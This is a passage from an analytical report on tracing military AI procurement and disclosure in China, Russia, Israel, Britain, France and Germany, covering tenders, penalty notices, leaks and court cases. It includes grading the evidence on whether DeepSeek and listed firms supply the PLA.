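Later tenders help in following the supply of American chips. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA laboratory's request in May 2025 for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which companies cannot export to China without a US licence. The request is good evidence that the laboratory wanted the chips, but not that it got them. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware since 2023. They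 argue for tighter export limits, but acknowledge that the documents cannot show how many American chips the PLA uses and that many of its tenders require Chinese technology.

The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* also used procurement records, but started from the more than 120 Chinese firms that Nvidia lists as partners on its website. At least 23 of them had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that the United States has put under export restrictions for their military ties, and one of the customers was a PLA unit. Some tenders specified Nvidia chips by name. But the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products, and a company that resells Nvidia hardware may sell an army only cables and screens. The method works well for choosing which deals to investigate, but each deal then needs its own evidence.

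### Penalty notices

The PLA also often publishes its penalties against suppliers. Natto Thoughts, a threat-intelligence group, found at least 21 penalties against Chinese cybersecurity companies between 2021 and 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans*. All were for misconduct in bidding, not faulty products. The group compared the PLA's notices with the companies' own disclosures and Chinese press reports, which makes the list more reliable than the notices alone.

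The PLA penalizes suppliers by putting them on one of three lists: a warning list for early concerns, a suspension list for confirmed but limited violations, and a public blacklist for serious offences. Blacklisting can mean a lifetime ban that extends to affiliated companies and executives. The warning list is private, so outsiders usually learn of a problem only when it has become fairly serious.

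In 2024 the PLA accused Beijing TopSec Network Security, an indirect subsidiary of one of China's firewall pioneers, of colluding with other bidders on an Army contract and suspended it from certain services for three years. Investigators later extended the suspension to every branch of the armed forces, and in January 2026 the PLA banned the company for life. Venustech, another firewall pioneer, has so far only been suspended. A regional command suspended its subsidiary in August 2024, and the suspension was extended to all military bidding in February 2025 and to the parent company in April 2026.

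These notices are strong evidence that a company wanted military work. TopSec had to take part in the bidding for an Army contract to rig it, so a researcher can say that it took part even without finding any award to the company. The notices do not show whether TopSec won that contract or what it would have supplied. They also help date a company's relationship with the military, because a company under a lifetime ban should win no new contracts. Natto Thoughts believes that the PLA still depends heavily on the punished firms, so a researcher should keep watching their affiliates and any successor companies.

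Universities also appear in penalty notices. The PLA suspended four of them from procurement on 9 November 2025 after an investigation into bid-rigging, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2025). CSET's data lists AI-related contracts won by all four. The contract records and the penalty notice separately point to a relationship between these universities and the PLA, which makes a mistaken identity or a misread notice much less likely.

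The PLA's accusations against its suppliers deserve more caution than the supplier relationships they reveal, because the PLA investigates the suppliers itself, decides the penalty, and publishes little of its evidence. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese universities given military procurement ban for rigging bidding process*, the PLA's Cyberspace Force barred two universities in Chengdu and named their former presidents, but gave no details of the bid-rigging. A careful account would say that the PLA banned these universities for bid-rigging, without asserting that they did it.

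### Patents, papers and company registers

Patents and scientific papers can reveal work that a supplier's contracts do not. The Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, won five contracts in CSET's data, including one to develop algorithms for processing audio. Its patents cover subjects missing from the award notices, including algorithms for groups of drones and for air combat.

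China's patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after it is filed, so the work it describes is usually at least a year and a half old by then. Defence patents stay secret. Many published patents never led to a product, partly because Chinese authorities subsidised patents for many years. A patent on drone swarms is fair evidence that an organisation has studied them, but weak evidence that it has built one for the PLA.

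Scientists at the PLA Information Engineering University have listed their affiliation on papers as the civilian-sounding "Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute". If a company scientist has written a paper with someone from an unfamiliar institute, a researcher should look up the institute's address and its staff's earlier papers before deciding that the work was civilian.

Company registers help connect a contract with the people behind it. Every Chinese company has to register its shareholders, its legal representative and its registered capital, which is the sum that shareholders have promised to invest. For example, iFlytek Digital's name suggests that it belongs to iFlytek, a large speech-recognition company that the United States put under export restrictions in 2019. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among the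 ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership. An accurate account would therefore attribute the 20 contracts to iFlytek Digital and mention its ties to iFlytek.

Companies also advertise their military work. Beijing Magicode, which won three contracts in CSET's data, says on its website that several branches of the PLA use its combat simulations for training and war games. Companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate such claims, but this one is consistent with the award notices and also explains what the software is for.

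### Stock-exchange filings

Companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen have to publish annual reports and announce events that could move their share price. PIESAT, a Shanghai-listed satellite-data company, won a $572,622 contract for a data-analysis and AI system, and a researcher can use its published accounts to judge how much military work on that scale matters to the business. Filings can also confirm a ban on selling to the armed forces, since investors would want to know about it.

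However, the rules leave a large gap. Listed companies must not disclose state secrets, and regulations in force since July 2025 set out how they can withhold these and delay or omit commercial secrets. Under a 2008 rule, defence suppliers must disguise sensitive financial information with code names or by merging several items into one figure. This is why Chinese prospectuses often list a military buyer as "Customer A". An investor can see that one unnamed customer accounts for a third of a company's sales, but not whether that customer is a missile factory or a naval academy.

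The 2025 regulations also forbid companies to use secrecy as advertising, for example by hinting at important military work they cannot discuss, presumably because the regulator thought companies would be tempted to. A filing that mentions classified customers is still better evidence than a boast on a website, because the company can face penalties for a false filing. American filings have similar gaps, but the underlying contracts may still become public through a FOIA request or a lawsuit.

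### Secrecy law and the lack of a way round it

Chinese officials have wide discretion over what counts as secret. Brussee (2026) explains in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* that they can treat a document as secret even without a secrecy label if its contents could bear on national security. A revised state secrets law, in force since May 2024, also requires officials to protect "work secrets", which are less sensitive than state secrets but could cause harm if disclosed.

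The counter-espionage law is more dangerous for researchers. Since July 2023 it has covered documents and data related to national security and interests, as well as state secrets, and it does not define those interests. A prosecutor could arguably apply it to someone who collects public award notices for a foreign think tank. Even before the change, in March 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five Chinese employees.

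The official reason for tightening the rules is that harmless pieces of information can reveal a secret when combined. An analysis on the website of China's state secrets administration made this argument in 2018 and referred many times to foreign intelligence services and open-source investigators. In 2022 the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to guard against leaks that could result from combining published government data.

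This worry is reasonable, and the US government shares it, which is why the Department of Defense's entries appear late on USAspending.gov. As the Chinese officials feared, CSET's two studies combined thousands of minor notices into a picture of the PLA's priorities. But the same argument could justify withholding almost any record, since almost any record could be part of a larger picture, and officials can use it to hide abuses. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office drew on Chinese government websites to warn of possible crimes against humanity in Xinjiang. Chinese authorities then took down several of those sources and put them back without the sensitive passages.

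China has had open government information regulations since 2008, and citizens can sue a civilian agency that refuses their requests, much as FOIA requesters can. The regulations do not cover the PLA, which the Communist Party leads through the Central Military Commission, and Chinese law requires courts to reject suits over acts of state in national defence. The party also leads the courts, so a judge would be very unlikely to order the release of a military contract even if the law allowed it.

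China's legislature, the National People's Congress, has the formal power to set up committees of inquiry and demand documents, but the Communist Party controls its membership and agenda. No Chinese legislator has published anything like the letters that American senators sent to OpenAI and xAI. Chinese newspapers report the penalties that the PLA announces, but censors supervise what they write about the armed forces. Chinese reporters could not safely have investigated how the PLA uses a company's model in an operation, the way American reporters investigated the use of Claude.

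A researcher on China therefore depends on what the PLA and its suppliers choose to publish, apart from the occasional leak or foreign intelligence finding. If the PLA stopped posting tenders, no outsider could make it resume. But it would get fewer bids, and corruption would be easier. For now, these drawbacks seem to do more than any law to keep the PLA posting notices.

### Access from abroad

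Even published information is getting harder to reach from outside China. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, says Chinese authorities are releasing less information, even to their own citizens, especially on subjects such as technology policy. It says they are also blocking foreigners from some of what they still release at home.

Brussee measured how many of the Chinese government's websites foreigners can open. In November 2025 he sent requests to all 13,508 of them through home internet connections in 14 places around the world. He gave each site three chances to respond, each lasting 15 seconds. He used connections in Shanghai as a baseline to distinguish sites that were closed to foreigners from sites that were broken.

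Brussee found that 91.3 percent of the sites opened from Shanghai, compared with about 65 percent from Hong Kong and Taiwan. Less than half opened from everywhere else, ranging from 49.7 percent in South Africa to 46.7 percent in the Netherlands. Only about a tenth of the sites showed explicit geo-blocking, which means refusing visitors because of where they are. The results therefore do not support the claim that China blocks foreigners from half of its government websites. Some servers rejected the foreign request. Others hid the site's numerical address from foreign domain name servers, which look up those addresses, so the request never arrived.

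Most of the other failures, close to 40 percent of all requests from abroad, were time-outs. When Brussee traced one of these requests, it got to China quickly and then bounced between Beijing and three other cities without reaching the server. Time-outs were more common in certain inland areas and rarer in politically sensitive Tibet and Xinjiang, which suggests poor connections more than deliberate blocking. Local officials have little reason to fix this, because Beijing marks them down for leaks and for sites that load slowly inside China but does not test whether the sites load from abroad.

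The explicit blocking also looks more like local caution than a national order. Anhui province began consistently blocking foreign visitors in October 2022, and the Supreme People's Court began blocking them from its Chinese-language site in September 2023. Jiangxi province blocked its provincial sites in early 2025 and then reopened them. The United States also blocks users in mainland China and Hong Kong from a range of government and military websites.

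Brussee tested civilian government sites, so his figures do not measure access to the PLA's procurement website. They are still relevant to tracing companies, because local governments publish a lot about the firms they support. iFlytek Digital is based in Hefei, the capital of Anhui, where at least some of the city's sites block visitors from abroad. A researcher who cannot open a page there should try a web archive or a testing service with servers inside China before concluding that officials have deleted it.

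The commercial databases are a greater loss. In 2022 and 2023 foreigners lost access to Qichacha, a leading source on company ownership, and to parts of both CNKI, China's main academic database, and Wind, a financial-data provider. The internet regulator cited a cybersecurity review in CNKI's case. Aiqicha, another company database, shows visitors from outside the mainland a notice that laws and regulations prevent it from serving them for now.

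Apart from geo-blocking, some of these services have cancelled foreign customers' licences, and others require a Chinese phone number, which the phone company ties to the owner's identity card. A foreign researcher can sometimes get round these restrictions by asking a colleague in China to look up a company. The search is then recorded under the colleague's real name, and the colleague risks arrest under the counter-espionage law.

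## Tracing military AI work in Russia, Israel and Europe

Outsiders can see more of America's military AI than of China's, but in Russia, Israel and Europe visibility is only loosely tied to democracy. Russia and China are both autocracies, but Russia has closed public access to the kind of procurement records that the PLA still posts. Israel has an elected government, yet its best-known military AI relationship became public through leaks and a British newspaper. Britain's defence ministry broke a law that requires it to publish large contracts.

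### Russia

Russia's armed forces never bought much openly. Transparency International Ukraine's *Procurement in the RF* describes how the military bought weapons and ammunition in closed auctions, inviting each supplier personally, but had to buy stationery and toilet paper in open auctions like any other public body. The open auctions had some value to investigators, because an order for servers or building work can reveal where a unit is and who supplies it.

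The government closed the records in stages. It first told the Defence Ministry and two intelligence agencies, the FSB and the SVR, to hold their defence and security tenders without posting details on the state procurement website. Interfax's *Five security, defense, and law enforcement agencies to do all procurement* dates this step to 2019. The Tribune's *The Cabinet of Ministers approved a list of five departments*, a reprint from the Russian state news agency TASS, dates it to 2017. The earlier date is more likely because Interfax also reports that the measure was due to expire in mid-2019.

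From 1 January 2022 the closure covered all purchases, whether or not they were for defence, by those three bodies, the National Guard, the Federal Protection Service and their subordinate companies. The government announced this almost four months before it invaded Ukraine, so wartime secrecy can't fully explain it, though preparation for the war might.

Russia lets state companies under sanctions keep their purchases off the procurement website, so that foreign governments cannot use the records to extend the sanctions. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Sealing sanctioned Russian state companies procurement data skewed statistics* (2022), citing the Moscow newspaper Kommersant, reports that the recorded purchases of state companies fell from 11.5 trillion roubles to 5.5 trillion in the first half of 2022. The recorded fall is misleading because even the Finance Ministry could no longer see about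 half of the purchases.

The fear behind this rule is reasonable, because Western officials do look for sanctions targets in public records. But most of the purchases the rule hides are not secret even by Russian standards. In FAS Russia's *Procurement of "sanctioned" companies should be conducted in a competitive way*, the competition regulator's deputy head said that the vast majority of these purchases fell outside the state defence order, and that the platforms handling them did not need a licence to work with state secrets. He wanted more platforms, to attract more bidders and save money. So far, the PLA has given more weight to attracting bidders than the Russian government has.

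Gathering military information by other means has also become dangerous. The Moscow Times' *Russia Bans Public Discussions of Army Strategy, Troop Morale, Mobilization* (2022) describes an FSB order, in force since December 2022, that contains a 60-point list of unclassified subjects, including weapons, training and the structure of the armed forces. Russian law lets the authorities label people who collect information on these subjects "foreign agents".

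Much of the best evidence now comes from the battlefield. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency disclosed the components of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could find and choose targets by itself. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the drone's computer was a Chinese Leetop A203 built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone* also names component suppliers, including the Russian company Khimevraziya and two Chinese firms. Later in June, the agency described AI features in a new version of the Geran-2, Russia's copy of an Iranian attack drone, according to Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*.

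The agency is fighting a war against Russia and has an interest in embarrassing the countries whose parts it finds. Its claims about hardware are still fairly trustworthy, because circuit boards carry markings that other investigators can check. Its claim that the V2U picks its own targets is harder to assess. The Nvidia module can run image-recognition software, but photographs of a circuit board cannot show what software the Russians installed or who wrote it. The module is also an ordinary commercial product, so finding one in a drone is weak evidence of Nvidia's conduct, just as a PLA download is weak evidence of DeepSeek's. Investigators know the weapon is in use but not who developed its AI, which is the reverse of the problem with Chinese award notices.

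Sanctions lists identify some of the organisations involved. In June 2026 the European Union listed the ERA Military Innovation Technopolis and the Foundation for Advanced Studies, which it said the Russian government had set up to develop unmanned systems for military use. The announcement, EEAS's *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine*, also names Rustakt, a Russian drone maker, and Shenzhen Minghuaxin, a Chinese company. StateWatch, a Ukrainian research group, reports that Minghuaxin provided most of Rustakt's components and that the foundation funded two unmanned ground vehicles, Nerekhta and Marker.

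An EU sanctions listing deserves more trust than a minister's remark, because the company can challenge it in the EU's courts and officials need evidence they can defend. The listings of ERA, Rustakt and Minghuaxin may not be independent evidence, however, since StateWatch had already named all three in its own study and the EU may have relied on the same material. Readers also need to check why the EU listed each organisation. The June package includes NTK, which helped Moscow's city government develop facial recognition for tracking protesters and journalists, but that is police work and doesn't show a military relationship.

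None of these organisations develops AI models commercially. Neither the drones nor these listings can establish whether Yandex or Sber, Russia's leading commercial AI developers, work for the army.

### Israel

Israeli journalists have to submit reports on many security subjects to a military censor, who can cut or ban them before publication. The rule formally applies to foreign correspondents in Israel too, but the censor has little power over editors abroad. Israel's freedom of information law excludes military intelligence, so nobody could have used it to obtain the cloud contracts of Unit 8200, the army's electronic eavesdropping unit.

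On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call revealed that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store and process vast quantities of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, according to Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025). The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people from the company and from Israeli military intelligence. Israeli and Palestinian journalists run +972 and Local Call, so local journalists took part in the investigation.

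Earlier that year the Associated Press had published its own investigation of the military's reliance on Azure. Microsoft employees had also put pressure on the company by protesting openly against its work for Israel, and The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* reports that a dozen of them were fired or arrested. The details, however, came from people who talked to reporters in private.

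In May 2025, after a first review, Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. It began a second review after The Guardian's article. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave employees the first results on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Investigators had read financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the Israeli defence ministry's stored data, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They found evidence supporting "elements" of the article, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

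Many news reports overstated the review's findings. SC Media wrote that the review had "confirmed" the use of Microsoft's tools for mass surveillance. Smith's letter does not go that far, and the review could hardly have established what was in the files without opening them. Storage and billing records can show that a customer kept a very large amount of data in a certain country, but identifying the data as phone calls required people with knowledge of the unit. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not access.

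Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services, but did not end the relationship. Smith wrote that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue, and the review was still under way.

Microsoft's decision may have had little effect on the surveillance. The Guardian's sources said the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. If the sources were right, exposure ended Microsoft's part in the work and left outsiders knowing less about where the work went next.

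The Israeli business daily Globes covered the affair in *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* by quoting The Guardian and Smith's letter. Israeli outlets often cover subjects that the censor restricts by quoting foreign media, but any newspaper might also quote a competitor that broke a story. The parliamentary committee that oversees the army meets mostly in private, and it did not reveal the arrangement.

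This relationship became visible mostly because of the supplier Unit 8200 chose. The unit had put its data with an American company whose employees could leak and protest, and which had to answer to customers and shareholders abroad. If the unit had kept everything on its own servers, outsiders would probably know much less, even though Israel would be just as democratic.

### Britain

Britain has the strictest publication rules of the countries in this section. The *Procurement Act 2023* (2023) requires a public body to publish a notice before it signs a contract and another within 30 days of signing. If the contract is worth more than £5 million, the body must usually also set at least three performance indicators, and it must publish a copy of the contract within 90 days.

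Palantir, an American company that makes data-analysis and AI software, is a good test of these rules. In December 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence announced that it would give the company a three-year contract worth £240.6 million. Its *UK5* (2025), the notice issued before signing, describes "data analytics capabilities supporting critical strategic, tactical and live operational decision making". The notice doesn't mention artificial intelligence, so a keyword search for AI contracts would miss it.

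The most informative passage explains why the ministry did not invite other bids, which it had to justify. Officials wrote that the ministry's data analysis runs on an architecture that only Palantir can license, and that changing suppliers would disrupt military operations and planning already in progress. A reader can conclude that British forces depend on the software for real operations, but the passage does not identify which units use it or for which decisions.

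The Ministry of Defence published its post-signing notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), on time in January. The notice's performance indicators cover the platform's availability, the speed of technical support, and programme deadlines. The longest entry covers social commitments, such as creating jobs and reducing the risk of modern slavery. The ministry also offered there to provide a redacted copy of the contract on request after 90 days, "in line with the Procurement Act".

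The Act contains no such arrangement, as Amin (2026) pointed out in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract*. The ministry should have published the contract by the end of March. When Amin asked about it in November, an official told him that the delay was an "admin error" and that there was no particular reason for it. The ministry promised to publish a redacted copy "imminently", but had not done so when his article appeared on 12 November.

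The official's explanation is believable. Amin cites research by Transparency International, which found that three in ten contracts signed under the Act were still unpublished, so the problem goes well beyond defence. But a researcher who finds a contract missing can't normally tell whether officials forgot to publish it or deliberately withheld it. Section 94 of the Act lets officials withhold information to protect national security. They must usually announce that they are doing so, unless the announcement would itself harm national security.

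Officials can also exempt a whole contract from the Act's rules on competition and transparency. In June 2026 the UK government's *Protecting the UK's national security through public procurement* told departments to consider this exemption for purchases in four sectors, including AI. The guidance requires a separate decision for each purchase and forbids using the exemption for other purposes. Even so, British notices may become a less complete guide to military AI while the armed forces are buying more of it.

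Payment records show more of the spending than contract notices do. Colbert (2026), in *Revealed*, combined freedom of information replies with departments' spending records and found that the defence ministry had spent £196 million on Palantir from April 2021 to 2026. The ministry's previous main contract with the company, signed in 2022, was worth £75.2 million, according to Empty City's *Land and Expand*. Other published contracts may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The Financial Times, which Amin cites, put the ministry's spending outside published contracts at £186 million over a decade. This figure overlaps with Colbert's £196 million, so adding them would count some spending twice.

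Freedom of information requests also uncovered Palantir's advice to the ministry on buying software, which no contract notice would cover. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Revealed*, obtained the minutes of a council where ministers and officials meet large defence suppliers. The minutes and reports showed that the ministry had asked Palantir to lead a review of the ministry's software purchasing. Palantir's British head presented 35 recommendations to a minister in February 2026, including one to expand proven contracts without new competitions. By May the ministry had rejected only one of the 35 outright.

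Members of Parliament learned less from the ministry. In a Commons debate on 10 February, covered in Westminster Brief's *Ministry of Defence*, the minister replied that officials had followed all the procedures and published a notice. His written answers, summarised in UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award*, repeated the legal grounds in that notice. He gave more information in response to a narrower question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026). Asked whether the defence secretary had discussed the contract with Palantir's chief executive in September 2025, he said no, but disclosed that the secretary's briefing for the meeting had mentioned it. So the ministry was expecting the deal about three months before it told the public.

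### France and Germany

EU law requires defence ministries to send a notice for publication within 48 days of awarding a defence contract above a set value, though they may leave out details whose release would harm defence interests. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a government withhold any information whose release it considers contrary to its essential security interests. The article can also exempt arms purchases from the notice rules. The EU's AI Act doesn't make up for these exceptions, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

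In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, France's leading developer of AI models. The agreement gave all the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and services, on infrastructure under French control. The ministry gave no price. A framework agreement only sets the terms for later orders, so the announcement shows that the ministry deals directly with Mistral, but not how much the forces buy or how they use it. Anyone may request French government documents and go to court if refused, but the law protects defence secrets. Parliament votes on the defence budget but does not approve individual contracts.

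German legislators have more power. The budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, must approve every defence purchase above €25 million, and in February 2026 it approved a purchase of attack drones from Helsing, a Munich company that develops military AI. German journalists often obtain the committee's confidential papers, which tend to give more detail about price and purpose than a contract notice. Smaller purchases do not need the committee's approval, and a software licence can easily cost less than the threshold.

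A search of contract notices for Helsing's name could also miss work the company does as part of a larger contract. In 2023, for example, Helsing and the Swedish company Saab announced that Germany had chosen them to equip Eurofighter jets for electronic warfare, in a programme led by Airbus.

Parliamentary questions can mislead by assuming facts that have not been confirmed. In November 2026 the British MP Clive Lewis asked the Foreign Office about Palantir's loss of contracts, or exclusion from bidding, in France, Switzerland and the German army. The Foreign Office replied that it had no contracts with Palantir (UK Parliament, *Palantir*, 2026). It did not confirm or deny the losses or exclusions, so the question is a lead to follow up in French and German records, not evidence that they happened.

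Democracy seems to matter more for what happens when someone notices a gap than for what governments publish unprompted. Amin could quote the law to the British defence ministry and get it to admit a mistake. A Russian reporter who asked the same of the Defence Ministry would have no duty to publish contracts to cite, and could end up on the foreign-agents register. Israel falls in between, because its reporters can investigate the army but must show the censor what they find.

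| Case | Disclosure duty | Press | Oversight | Source that revealed most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | None for Defence Ministry purchases since 2022; sanctioned state companies may hide theirs | Mainly exiled and Ukrainian outlets | No independent parliament or courts | Captured drones |
| Israel | Freedom of information law excludes military intelligence | Active, but subject to a military censor | Parliamentary committee, mostly in closed session | Leaked Microsoft documents and intelligence sources |
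| Britain, France and Germany | Notices for most large contracts, with security exemptions | Free to investigate | Parliamentary questions; committee approval in Germany above €25 million | Britain: information requests and spending records. France: the ministry's announcement. Germany: budget committee papers |

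## Weighing the evidence and comparing countries

In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and that this support went "above and beyond open-source access" to its models. In the story, which the Taipei Times carried, the official said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions, and counted more than 150 references to the company in procurement records of the PLA and linked organisations. Reuters could not verify those references.

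The accusation mixes the claim that the PLA uses DeepSeek's models, which it can do without the company's help, with the claim that DeepSeek itself supplies the PLA. Most of the public evidence supports only the first claim.

### Grading the evidence on DeepSeek

A signed contract with the PLA, or an award notice naming DeepSeek as the winner, would come close to proving that the company is a supplier. Records of its employees helping a military customer would be almost as strong. A government's statement is weaker evidence when nobody else can see what it is based on. If another firm sells the PLA a system built on DeepSeek's model, that is weaker still, because the firm could simply have downloaded the model. A tender specifying DeepSeek shows only what a buyer wanted.

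How types of evidence rank depends on the claim. Another firm's contract to supply the PLA with DeepSeek's models is some of the best evidence that the PLA uses those models, but it is poor evidence that DeepSeek itself is a supplier.

| Evidence | Published example | That DeepSeek supplies the PLA | That the PLA uses its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or award notice naming DeepSeek as supplier | None reported by Reuters or by Cheung and Lau | Close to proof | Strong |
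| Records of DeepSeek staff helping a military user | None | Strong | Strong |
| Government statement without published evidence | State Department, 2025 | Moderate at most | Moderate |
| Another firm's contract for a system built on the model | Shanxi 100 Trust | Weak | Strong |
| PLA tender asking for the model | A dozen seen by Reuters | Weak | Fair |
| Patent, paper or advertisement | Norinco's P60 vehicle | Very weak | Fair |

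In October 2025, The Jerusalem Post carried the Reuters review of papers, patents and tenders. The review found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. These counts show which model PLA buyers preferred, but not which company is closer to the PLA.

Reuters also described the P60, a military vehicle that drives itself at up to 50 kilometres per hour on support missions. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled it in February 2025 as "powered by DeepSeek". DeepSeek's best-known model had been public for only a few weeks by then, so Norinco probably added it to a vehicle that was already largely finished. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not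 verify this claim. Even if it is true, it describes the university's work, and DeepSeek the company may have had no part in it.

The official's 150 references are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Suppose that each is 2 percent more likely if DeepSeek works for the PLA than if it does not. Together they would multiply the odds that it does by almost 20 (1.02^150 ≈ 19.5) if they were independent, but they are far from independent. PLA buyers ask for DeepSeek for much the same reasons, that it is free, Chinese and well known, and a single purchase can produce several documents. The 150 references also probably overlap with the tenders that Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation's researchers read, so adding the three counts together would probably count some documents more than once.

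The contracts that Cheung and Lau studied for Jamestown show more, because somebody was paid to deliver something. Shanxi 100 Trust, the winner they describe most fully, may work on classified projects and appears to earn a significant share of its revenue from defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi. All of those contracts were for AI hardware. DeepSeek may have earned nothing from them, though some integrators may pay it for technical support. A PLA award notice would not normally mention such payments, so the integrators' own websites and accounts are worth checking.

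Some of Cheung and Lau's findings count slightly against the idea that DeepSeek builds special models for the PLA. Authors at a PLA artillery academy complained that R1, one of DeepSeek's published models, is too large for small drones and vehicles. Another published model, V3, sometimes gave unstable or risky advice, including "over-aggressive target assignments". Both complaints concern models that anyone could download. If DeepSeek had built a version for the military, these authors apparently did not have it, though another unit might.

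The remaining evidence is the American government's word. The official may well have seen intelligence that the public cannot, and the claim about technology services is specific enough to be true or false. But the official gave no names, dates or documents. In the same interview, the official accused DeepSeek of using shell companies in Southeast Asia to get round American chip controls, but declined to say whether it had succeeded. In October a State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support, wording almost identical to the official's in June. The accusation is a little more credible because the department put its name to it, but it came from the same source.

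PLA units and their contractors use DeepSeek's models. The American government says the company helps them directly but has published no evidence of it. Searching the winner field of award notices for DeepSeek's registered Chinese company name is a better way to look for that evidence than searching the full text for "DeepSeek", which will mostly return more requests for the model.

### The 1260H list as evidence

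The Department of Defense publishes a list of companies it considers Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after the section of the 2021 defence act that created it. The legal test for listing a company is much looser than proof of military work, though journalists often treat a listing as proof.

A company must do some kind of business, operate directly or indirectly in the United States, and meet one of two tests. It meets the ownership test if the PLA or one of several other Chinese bodies owns or controls it, or if it is "affiliated with" one of them, which the law defines as being "in close formal or informal association". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) lists these bodies, which include the police, the industry ministry (MIIT) and SASAC, the agency that manages the central government's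 state-owned companies. A company meets the alternative test if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. Congress widened both tests in December 2024, and a company can now meet them without ever having sold anything to the PLA.

On 8 June 2026 the department added 65 companies, 17 of them parent companies, bringing the list to 188. The additions included Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two grounds for all three: indirect affiliation with SASAC, and contributions to military-civil fusion through projects with MIIT. Neither ground refers to a military customer or an AI model. Even so, the department's contractors may not use a listed company's AI products on its contracts without a waiver.

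The department had published a very similar list on 13 February and had it taken down about an hour later without explanation. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military*, the main difference was that the February version appeared to drop two memory chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, which the June version kept. The June list came a few weeks after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Diplomacy may have affected the timing, but the department has not said so. A researcher who relied on the February list would have had to change their mind about CXMT twice in four months without any new evidence about the company.

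The list covers only companies that operate in the United States, so a company's absence from it doesn't show that the company has no military ties. DeepSeek was not among the companies added in June, but this doesn't necessarily undercut the State Department's accusation, because the department that keeps the list may have decided that DeepSeek does not operate in the United States. It removed ten companies in June for that reason, including Taiji Computer, which is part of CETC, the biggest state-owned winner in CSET's award notices.

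The companies deny the charge. In its lawsuit, quoted in ABC News' *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026), Alibaba said that an independent board governs it, that it holds no military certification or licence, and that it has no relationship with SASAC. It added that every company in China, including American ones, has to comply with MIIT's rules, and that "a regulator is not an affiliate." BYD and Baidu also called their listings baseless, according to *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

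A general denial is weak evidence, because a company that did secret work for the PLA would deny it too, and Chinese secrecy law might require it to. Alibaba's statement about certification is stronger evidence, because other people can check it and lying to an American court is risky. The statement is also compatible with everything known about the PLA's use of Qwen, since an integrator can hold the certification and install the model.

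#### What the court cases established

The lawsuits have revealed more about the department's evidence than the list has. WuXi AppTec, which develops and makes drugs for other companies, appeared on the June list with one sentence of explanation: SASAC indirectly owned the company, which was also indirectly affiliated with the PLA and with SASTIND, the agency that oversees defence science. In May, WuXi had filed a FOIA request for the reasoning behind the same sentence and got no substantive answer. It saw the internal report behind the listing only after it sued.

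The report claimed that AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, held 5.32 percent of WuXi through an investment fund. The judge found this "flat-out wrong" (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The department had confused the share of the fund's money invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi that the fund owned. A small fund can put 5.32 percent of its money into a very large company and own almost none of it. The true stake was closer to 0.001 percent, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update*.

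For the rest of its evidence, the report cited five studies, or sets of studies, with universities that SASTIND supervises, and one that a WuXi subsidiary in Shanghai conducted with the PLA General Hospital. Joint research can be a military relationship, but a single medical study with a military hospital is weak support for calling a company with more than 4,000 customers a military one. On 7 August 2026 the court blocked the listing while the case continued. In November the department took WuXi off the list "without prejudice to relisting", according to the official notice quoted in *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026).

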